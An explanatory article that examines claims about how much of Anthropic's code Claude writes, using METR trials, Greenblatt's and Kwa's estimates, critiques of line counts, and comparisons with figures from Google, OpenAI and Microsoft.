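Claude can write nearly 100% of engineers' code and speed them up by less than 20%, because engineers do a lot besides typing. Suppose typing code takes 30% of an engineer's week and Claude takes over all of it, so its share of her code is 100%. The rest of her work still takes 70% of a week, so she works 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. If she also spends 10% of a week prompting Claude and checking its code, the same work takes 80% of a week, and she is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as fast.

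At Amodei's figure of a 15–20% speed-up, a week's work takes 83 to 87% of a week. This engineer would reach that speed if she spent 13 to 17% of the week supervising Claude, or about half the time she saved. That is a believable amount of supervision for early 2026. But Amodei didn't explain how he arrived at his figure, and he may have meant the company's overall progress instead of one engineer's work.

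Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned in the interview. Cherny used to spend perhaps half his day typing, so giving up typing could have made him at most twice as fast at the same tasks.

If every line takes equally long to type, going from 90% to 100% of the lines raises productivity only slightly, though Amodei also said it makes "a big difference in productivity". Leaving supervision aside, the engineer still types for 3% of the week when Claude writes 90% of the lines, and works 1.37 times as fast, compared with 1.43 when Claude writes them all.

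He could still be right if the last tenth of the lines are the hardest. If they took up half of her typing time, handing them over would raise her speed from 1.18 to 1.43 times her original speed. He could also be right because an engineer who never has to type can leave several agents running at once, as Cherny does. The calculation doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that she does one thing at a time and has a fixed list of tasks.

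### When AI adds to the code

People rarely stick to a fixed list of tasks, so AI can add code as well as replace code they would have written. If AI writes A lines and people write H, the AI share is A/(A+H), which rises when A grows or H falls. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. The AI share is 90% if the engineer now writes 10 lines and AI writes 90, and it is also 90% if the engineer still writes 100 and AI adds 900. Total output is unchanged in the first case and ten times larger in the second.

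| | Lines she writes | Lines AI writes | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| AI adds code | 100 | 700 | 800 | 87.5% |
| AI replaces her typing | 12.5 | 87.5 | 100 | 87.5% |

She saves seven-eighths of her typing time if AI writes code she would otherwise have typed, but none if AI adds 700 extra lines. Any benefit in the second case depends on what those lines are worth.

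The total in the middle row grows eightfold, as did the daily merged lines of Anthropic's typical engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In May, up to 20% of the company's merged lines were not credited to Claude. At that share, the typical engineer's uncredited lines alone could be 1.6 times the total an engineer merged per day in 2024, before Claude Code existed.

It would be tempting to conclude that people at Anthropic type more than ever, which would be odd at a company where some staff have typed no code for months. But the uncredited lines also include auto-generated files and the lines of Claude's that the pipeline missed. This invented breakdown is one way the numbers could work:

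| Lines per engineer per day | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by people | 90 | 30 |
| Generated by ordinary programs | 10 | 70 |
| Written by Claude and credited to it | 0 | 665 |
| Written by Claude and missed | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 800 |

Claude gets credit for 83% of the lines in 2026. The remaining 135 lines are more than the engineer's entire output in 2024, even though she types a third as much as she did then.

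The eightfold rise also may not describe the "typical" engineer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who analyzed the rise's implications, points out that it compares averages, or total code divided by the number of contributors. If nine engineers out of ten went from 100 lines a day to 200, and the tenth went from 100 to 6,200, the average would rise eightfold although most engineers' output had only doubled. Heavy users like Cherny probably raise Anthropic's average, though perhaps not as much as in this example.

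Kwa also reports that output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Krieger spoke, and 8 times in the second. Output therefore more than tripled in half a year, while the company's figure for Claude's share showed little change, going from 70–90% in January to more than 80% in May.

Anthropic conceded that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count measures quantity and not quality. It used the figure because it thought it still indicated an acceleration. Anthropic also said that it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, and that they produce more simply because AI writes more for them.

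That is a fair answer to the suspicion that staff pad their code on purpose. But even without a bonus for writing more code, Claude might use ten lines where a person would have used five, or people might ask for things they could do without.

### What the extra code is worth

Once people take on work they wouldn't otherwise have done, there is more than one answer to how much faster AI makes them. A note by METR (2026) explains this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing PRs. Each document or PR takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a PR but not for a document. If she still splits her day evenly, she finishes four documents and eight PRs.

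With AI, the four documents and four PRs she used to produce in a day would take six hours instead of eight, so she is 33% faster at that work. The work she now does in eight hours would have taken twelve without AI, so she is 50% faster at the new mix. The value of her output rises by an amount between these two figures, depending on how useful the extra PRs are. METR illustrates this with a simple formula in which the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and PRs, which gives a gain of 41%.

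The gap between the three gains widens as AI improves. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time a pull request takes from five hours to one, and the gains become 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work. An engineer who estimates how long last week's work would have taken by hand will get the highest of the three.

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick and it adds much less value than you would expect from the time saved. Kwa gives examples from METR's own staff, such as making a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, or redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

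Anthropic's June article has a more impressive example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were surely worth having, but counting them as four years of output would exaggerate the gain. The company had put the job off, presumably because it wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time.

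Kwa tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if they produce eight times as much code. His simplest formula is:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents are the shares of time that researchers spent on each kind of work before AI. He assumes each share was half. With eight times the code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83. METR's formula for documents and PRs works the same way.

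This is more than Amdahl's law allows for a fixed list of tasks. If coding takes half the week, even instant coding can only double someone's speed. Kwa's researchers exceed that limit because they take on work beyond the original list. They still spend half their time on code, produce eight times as much of it, and benefit from the extra, although each additional line is worth less than the one before.

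Kwa found that his estimate hardly depends on whether more code is useful without more thinking and experiments to go with it. If code is of little use without them, researchers will shift their time away from coding, and they must be coding 23 times as fast per hour to produce eight times as much. If code can replace the other work, they will spend most of their time coding and need to be only about five times as fast. His estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 in either case. He attributes this partly to a mathematical coincidence, because the estimate is least sensitive to the assumption when output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

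Other assumptions matter more. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, his estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. When he also assumed that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, it fell to around 2. His central estimate was about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, who notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest formula then gives a speed-up of 1.6. Kwa and Rush differ mainly over how much of the new code is useful, which Anthropic could investigate better than they can.

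Greenblatt raised the same doubt in his October 2025 post for Redwood Research. He guessed that even if AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic's staff have reason to use AI as much as possible, both to learn how to use it and to test their own product, and he added that the gain would be especially low if they were doing so.

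A reader commenting at Redwood Research objected that for this to be true, the quality of the code merged at Anthropic must have gone "way down". The reader argued that developers at good companies are responsible for what they put into a PR, whoever wrote it. The reader would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

A well-written PR can still be barely worth having, like the diagram of a project's tasks, even though review should keep out bad code, as the reader says. For engineers to finish a fixed list of work four times as fast, coding would also need to have taken up at least three-quarters of their time. Greenblatt's guess looks about right for the autumn of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level and Kwa's formula would have given 1.6 even if every line had been useful. The guess is harder to defend for the following spring, unless Rush is right about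 how much of the new code to discount.

### Feeling faster and being faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they already worked on regularly. The developers defined each task first, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

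The developers also wrote more code with AI. Kwa reports that, among the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't, PRs were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed. In this experiment, AI increased the number of lines but slowed the work down, so a manager who judged these developers by lines per PR would have recorded a substantial gain even though they took longer.

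Patel asked Amodei about the trial in February. Amodei replied that the productivity gain within Anthropic was unambiguous. He said the company was under so much commercial pressure that it had "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not", and that it could see the results every few months in its model launches.

The pressure doesn't prove much, since the developers in the trial didn't want to fool themselves either. Launches are better evidence, but they also depend on computing power and hiring. Patel pointed out that the leading labs kept overtaking one another, which is hard to explain if the lab with the best coding model has a large advantage. Amodei replied with his 15–20% figure. He said the effect had been too small to matter at 5% and was only now becoming one of several factors that mattered.

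The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it can't show how much faster developers were a year later. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR published the results three weeks after Krieger's remark (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
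| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no change in speed. But METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers wouldn't join a study that made them do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

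METR's data excluded any tenfold speed-up on such a task. Some of the missing tasks were presumably Cadillac tasks, which the developer would never have spent 20 hours on. Leaving them out therefore biases the estimate of time saved more than the estimate of value. METR also had trouble timing people who worked on something else while an agent ran, as Cherny does all day.

Other methods tend to err in the opposite direction, overstating the gain. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff, all from January 2026, and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR's researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The method covers only tasks that people chose to give Claude, which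 are the ones where they expected it to help.

The research group Epoch AI made a similar estimate for the public code of OpenAI's Codex, asking three AI models how long one experienced engineer, working without AI, would need to reproduce each merged pull request. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's output would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours. If the models' estimates are right, AI must be responsible for some of that output. Like the transcripts, though, these estimates measure how quickly people get through the tasks they now do, and some of those may not have been worth doing by hand.

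METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median answer for speed was that AI made them three times as fast. The median answers for how much more value they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. This gap is what one would expect from METR's document-and-PR example.

Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample also wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

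### Anthropic's poll and its discount

Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet released to the public. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude most Cadillac tasks. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may think about the tasks they do now instead of the ones they would have done without AI, which would raise their estimates.

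Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be "somewhat lower" because many respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases or the details of the definition, and because METR had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It didn't say how much lower. There is no simple way to apply the error from METR's trial, because the tools had changed a great deal and Anthropic's staff had much more practice with them.

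In April, Anthropic reported a similar average in its system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, and argued that it didn't mean research was advancing four times as fast. Promising ideas need testing at scale, and working faster doesn't increase the computing power available for that. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It had also followed up on several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan specified by a person.

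Greenblatt doubted that the fourfold figure measured how much faster staff were overall. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked how much faster employees would need to work at everything, including meetings, for Anthropic to do just as well without AI. He guessed about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. He stressed that he had little confidence in the exact number, but thought well-informed employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. He gave the share of lines of code written by AI as an example of a figure that is hard to convert into this kind of speed-up.

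His method for getting from staff speed to overall progress may help to explain Amodei's 15–20%. Greenblatt assumes that, with computing power held constant, research speeds up by the staff's speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For staff working 1.55 times as fast, that gives:

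(2/3 × 1.55^0.55) + 1/3 = 1.18

This is an 18% speed-up, within Amodei's range. The close match is partly luck, because Amodei was speaking two months earlier, when the models were somewhat weaker, and Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 plausible, which would give 9% or 24%. Still, Anthropic's staff could well have been working 50% faster while the company's overall progress sped up by less than 20%. Amodei's "total" probably refers to that overall speed-up.

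## How critics and supporters read the number

Supporters took the figure as proof that Anthropic's chief executive had correctly predicted the rise of AI coding. Some critics replied that lines of code were a bad measure long before AI, and others said that a company selling a coding tool is a poor source of figures about it.

### Whether it proved Amodei right

Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on 10 March 2025 that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what app to make and settle its overall design.

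At the Cisco summit, Krieger recalled of Amodei's prediction that "people thought it was crazy". ITPro wrote in its headline that Krieger's figure of "effectively 100%" validated the prediction. Krieger himself made the milder claim that Anthropic was "already seeing that trajectory" when Amodei spoke.

The remark would vindicate Amodei only if, by about 10 September 2025, AI was writing 90% of whatever code he meant. Krieger spoke almost five months after that date, so his figure can't show that the prediction came true on time. It is more relevant to the twelve-month prediction, which still had five weeks to run.

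The twelve-month prediction is hard to fault, because "may" allows for it not coming true. Six days before the year was up, Cherny estimated that Claude wrote "something like 80%" of the code at Anthropic. If Krieger was right, AI was writing "essentially all" of the code for most products. It was also doing so for individuals such as Cherny, but not for the company as a whole.

In mid-2025, before the 90% prediction's six-month deadline, Krieger told Lenny's Podcast that Claude Code was generating probably over 70% of Anthropic's PRs. In the first week of September, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew of The Information, a technology news site, concluded that the prediction had not come true. They wrote that more than six months had passed, but the deadline was still a few days away. They had asked Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated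 about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production.

A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but a later survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, supports the same conclusion. LeadDev asked how much of each organization's new code was created "at least in part" with an AI tool. Of the respondents who could answer, 52% said no more than a quarter, and only 4% said more than three-quarters. The wording favors the prediction because it includes code that AI only helped with, yet the prediction was still far off for the software industry as a whole.

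Amodei defended the claim, but only for some companies and teams. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and "a number of companies that we work with", then narrowed this to "many teams" as soon as Benioff questioned it. By February 2026 he was claiming 90% "at least at some places".

Greenblatt had also read the prediction as a claim about Anthropic, an interpretation he considered charitable. In his post for Redwood Research, he still concluded that it had not come true, because Claude was writing only about half of the company's merged lines. He objected more to how Amodei had handled the miss than to the miss itself. Amodei had qualified his answer without clearly correcting it, so journalists reported the unqualified version, and Greenblatt didn't blame them for that.

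The best case for Amodei is that AI was writing 90% of the code in some places by the deadline. Greenblatt accepted that a minority of Anthropic's teams had reached about 90% by October. Outside the company, the open-source developer Armin Ronacher wrote in September that AI had probably written more than 90% of an infrastructure component at his new company. But a prediction about "some places" is much easier to meet than one about "the code", because with thousands of teams trying these tools, a few were bound to reach 90% long before the rest. Nobody who heard Amodei in March would have thought he was predicting only that.

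| Whose code | Which code | When | AI share | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry's | Code that reached production | September 2025 | 20–25% (Claude's estimate) | No |
| Ronacher's | One new component | September 2025 | more than 90% | Yes |
| Some Anthropic teams' | Merged lines | October 2025 | about 90% (Greenblatt's estimate) | Yes |
| All of Anthropic's | Merged lines | October 2025 | about 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) | No |
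| Most Anthropic products' | Not specified | February 2026 | "effectively 100%" | Yes, but late |
| All of Anthropic's | Merged lines | May 2026 | more than 80% | Not by this count |
| All of Anthropic's | "Contributions" | September 2026 | more than 90% | Yes, a year late |

Greenblatt forecast that Anthropic would reach 90%, on a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction, or between December 2025 and June 2026. The official figure for May 2026, the fourteenth month, is more than 80%. Taken at face value, it suggests that Anthropic was going to narrowly miss Greenblatt's window as well.

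But Greenblatt was asking how much of the work people might otherwise do had gone to AI, and the official total includes generated files that nobody would type. The pipeline also fails to credit Claude with some of its lines. Suppose that out of every 100 lines merged in May, the pipeline credited 80 to Claude and missed another 4 that Claude wrote, and ordinary programs generated 7. Claude would then have written 84 of the 93 lines written by Claude or a person, or about 90%. The 4 and the 7 are invented, but they aren't unreasonably high. Greenblatt's forecast was probably right, and if not, it was off by a few months. Amodei's upper limit was six months, and the company as a whole probably took more than twice that.

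Greenblatt also scored his forecast against Amodei's. He read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months, and guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit lead means having given twice the probability to what happened, so if Amodei's forecast left a 35% chance of missing the deadline, Greenblatt's would have given it somewhat more than 70%. He worried that his post might discourage executives from making checkable predictions, and said he would go out of his way to praise those who made them.

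### More code from the same people

John Gruber had marked his calendar to revisit Amodei's prediction after a year, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder*, published on his blog Daring Fireball on 13 March 2026, he decided that Amodei had been nearly right. He thought AI might well have generated 90% of the lines of code written that day, and probably more.

He objected to the idea that AI had simply taken over lines that people would otherwise have typed. Much of AI's code goes into apps, services and libraries that nobody would have written before. People might be typing about as much code as they did a year earlier, with AI producing ten times that amount on top. AI's share would then be 10 out of 11, or 91%. If people kept typing the same amount and AI's output grew to 100 times that, its share would be 99%, and at 1,000 times it would be 99.9%.

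Gruber offered no data, and nobody counts all the code in the world, but there are signs that he was right about the growth. In another footnote to its June article, Anthropic reported that GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. The number of programmers can't have grown fourteenfold. Some of the increase may come from agents that commit after every small step, but much of it is presumably new code.

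LeadDev's survey doesn't contradict him either, since it covered organizations and not people who build apps at home over a weekend. Even within the survey, newer and smaller groups used AI more. At companies with fewer than ten engineers, 45% of respondents said that AI tools generated more than half of the new code.

His account fits the wider world better than it fits Anthropic, where people like Cherny stopped writing code by hand. But if AI can reach 90% by adding to the code people write, then a correct prediction would have implied nothing about how many programmers a company needs. Amodei seems to agree. In September 2025 he complained that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

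### Lines of code again

David Curlewis has described the AI share as lines of code "with a better publicist". Programmers have distrusted line counts for decades because a good programmer often solves a problem with less code. In 1982 the managers of Apple's Lisa computer project wanted engineers to report how many lines they wrote each week. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software to run faster with about 2,000 fewer lines, so he reported −2,000.

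Critics argue that the AI share is a poor measure of AI's work because it is one count of lines divided by another, and a count of lines is a poor measure of a programmer's work. In their view, expressing it as a percentage only makes it look more scientific.

Measuring AI code as a share avoids one problem with counting total lines. If people and Claude both start writing twice as many lines for the same job, the total doubles but the AI share stays the same. Extra length inflates the share only if Claude's code is longer than a person's. METR's Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long, a figure that can be used to estimate the inflation.

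| Claude's share of lines | Claude's lines at human length | Lines by people | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 50 | 40% |
| 80% | 53 | 20 | 73% |
| 90% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 100% | 67 | 0 | 100% |

Adjusting for long-winded code matters less as the share approaches 100%. Such code could make Anthropic's company-wide figure several points too high, but it can't explain Krieger's "effectively 100%", because when people type almost none of the code, Claude's share is close to 100% however many lines it uses. Curlewis's comparison is fairer as a criticism of what people infer from the share. Atkinson's best work that week would have counted against him. Similarly, the percentage doesn't reflect the work of an engineer whose main contribution is to stop Claude from adding a needless feature.

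Anthropic replied that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, and that the growth in merged lines "indicates an acceleration" even if it overstates the gain.

Not rewarding line counts avoids the mistake that Apple's managers made, but the share of code written by AI can still become a target. A measure tends to become less reliable when people are judged by it, and Anthropic sells other companies a dashboard that displays this share. A manager who wanted to see 80% could get it by telling staff to let Claude write tests that nobody needs.

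The argument from the trend is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. Even if line counts consistently overstate output, they can still show whether it is growing. According to Anthropic, merged lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. They climbed faster in 2026, as Claude worked for longer on its own. If line counts were only noise, they would be unlikely to stay flat for four years and then turn upward at those two points.

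The weakness of counting lines is that AI may have changed how much useful work a line represents. Writing a line took an engineer some effort in 2024, which gave people a reason to leave out code they didn't need. By 2026 it took almost no effort. The trend is good evidence that AI caused the growth in code, but weaker evidence that useful work grew at a similar rate.

Anthropic has better evidence of acceleration that doesn't involve counting lines. It gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Deleting 2,000 lines would count in Claude's favour if the program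 then ran faster. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Even so, Claude got much better at a kind of programming in which the amount of code doesn't matter.

### Whether to trust a seller

Companies pay Anthropic to have Claude write their code, so a high percentage advertises the product. It also supports the company's view that AI is advancing quickly. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei also had a personal reason to favour a high number, because it made his prediction look right. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about something as simple as the percentage of code.

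A claim from someone with an incentive to exaggerate may be true, but it is weak evidence on its own and needs support from people with less to gain. On 29 September 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that the idea of AI writing 90% of the code had mostly come from people selling AI tools, but that he was increasingly hearing it from more credible sources. His example was Ronacher, who created Flask, a widely used tool for building websites. Ronacher's account seems less like promotion because he also warned that agents make it easy to build systems that appear to work correctly but behave unpredictably when they run.

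Ronacher shows that a new project with an expert in charge could reach such a figure, but he can't confirm that Anthropic had reached it across most of its products.

In Anthropic's favour, the official figure it published in June was lower than the estimates its leaders had been giving. A company interested only in advertising would have kept quiet about the difference. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic also has an incentive to be honest, because its plan for reducing the risks of AI depends partly on people trusting what it says about AI's abilities. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that the June article contained "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

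An accurate figure of 100% at Anthropic could still mislead customers, because it is a poor forecast of what another company would get. As Greenblatt pointed out, Anthropic's staff have their own reasons to use Claude as much as possible. One employee described "leaning hard into Claudifying" for about a year. If an engineer there asks Claude for a two-line fix they could type in ten seconds, because that is how people at Anthropic work, Claude's share goes up and nobody saves any time. At a bank, the same engineer with the same tool might just type the fix.

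Greenblatt called for an official figure and suggested putting it in a system card. He said he would believe specific claims made there because they have more safeguards against falsehood than remarks in an interview.

In June, Anthropic explained in a footnote what it had counted. That information could have settled most of Greenblatt's October argument.

Anthropic left out details that others would need to check the result. "More than 80%" could mean 81% or 89%, and Anthropic didn't give the pipeline's error rate, the number of generated lines, the shares for different teams, or the length of the period it had measured. It also gave inconsistent baselines for the eightfold rise in output per engineer, using 2021–2025 in the introduction and 2024 in a later passage. The eightfold figure can't be exact for both, because output was already climbing in 2025. Anthropic published these figures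 in an essay arguing for a policy position, which one would expect to be checked less rigorously than a system card.

Some writers misreported even the more careful figure. Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, dropped the "more than". The Decoder put "over 90%" in its headline, although its article gave the official figure. By August, a widely shared post claimed Anthropic's president had revealed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explained that the number referred to code, not people.

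In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had already called for credible internal measurements of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, which would be more useful than the share of code. He thought such measurements would be "hard but doable".

Anthropic's next publication of this kind, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, appeared in September. It proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide up their computing power. It did not propose reporting the share of code written by AI.

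Anthropic gave much more detail about its new measure of research work than about the code figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI divided each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. From these grades, Anthropic concluded that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. The company put that share at less than 1% in February 2026, when Krieger said Claude was writing effectively all of the code for most products. The two figures cover different work, since product code isn't AI research, but anyone who took Krieger to mean that Claude was running Anthropic's development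 was badly mistaken.

Having Claude grade its own contribution won't satisfy people who distrust Anthropic. The company plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor measures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's assessment in the autumn was an early example of outside access. According to AP (2026), its main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Readers therefore still have to take some of the assessment on trust, though that is better than relying on an executive's word.

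Anthropic's most recent figure for code, the "more than 90%" in its prospectus, is a more formal but vaguer statement than the June one.

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Other companies have published percentages too, and it is tempting to put them in order.

| Company | When | Share | What the company or reporter said AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | generated new code |
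| Microsoft | April 2025 | 30% | generated "the company's code" |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | generated new code |
| Google | 2026 | 75% | generated new code, which developers then reviewed |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | about 80% | authored or co-authored code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | more than 80% | authored lines merged to production |

The Google figures come from The Decoder, and ITPro reported Microsoft's, which Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had announced. *RSI Is the New AGI* attributes OpenAI's figure to the company's president, Greg Brockman.

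Counting "co-authored" code could make OpenAI's number much higher. If a person and an AI model both work on a file, the whole file might count. In an extreme case, AI could co-author 80% of a company's code while writing 10% of the lines. *RSI Is the New AGI* also applies "authorship or co-authorship" to Anthropic's figure, although Anthropic wrote only that Claude had "authored" the code. A reader of that article would think the two companies had measured the same thing.

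Microsoft's number may not refer to new code. ITPro's wording allows it to mean that AI had generated 30% of all the code Microsoft owned in April 2025, including decades of Windows and Office, though Nadella probably didn't mean that. It would have been a far more startling claim than 30% of the code added that month.

Google's figures conflict. Its engineers Chandra and Tabachnyk put the AI share at 50% in June 2024, comparing the characters programmers accepted from AI with those they typed. Four months later the company reported 25%, and its figure didn't reach 50% again until the autumn of 2025. Google's programmers surely didn't halve their use of AI in those four months, so the company must have been counting something different. Its rise from 25% to 75% is meaningful only if it kept to one definition after that.

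The differences between the companies' figures are also small compared with the effect of the definition. The invented company with four groups of code could quote anything from 74% to 98% for the same month, a wider range than the gap between Google's 75% and Anthropic's "more than 80%".

Ranking companies by these percentages looks even less sensible for early 2025. Anthropic says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February of that year, by which time Google had already reported 25%. A ranking would put Anthropic far behind Google in using AI to program. The gap probably arose because Google was counting autocomplete, while Anthropic's staff were copying snippets from a chat window, which Anthropic's pipeline may not have been able to trace. If so, part of the rise from a few percent to more than 80% came from Claude's code becoming easier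 to detect.
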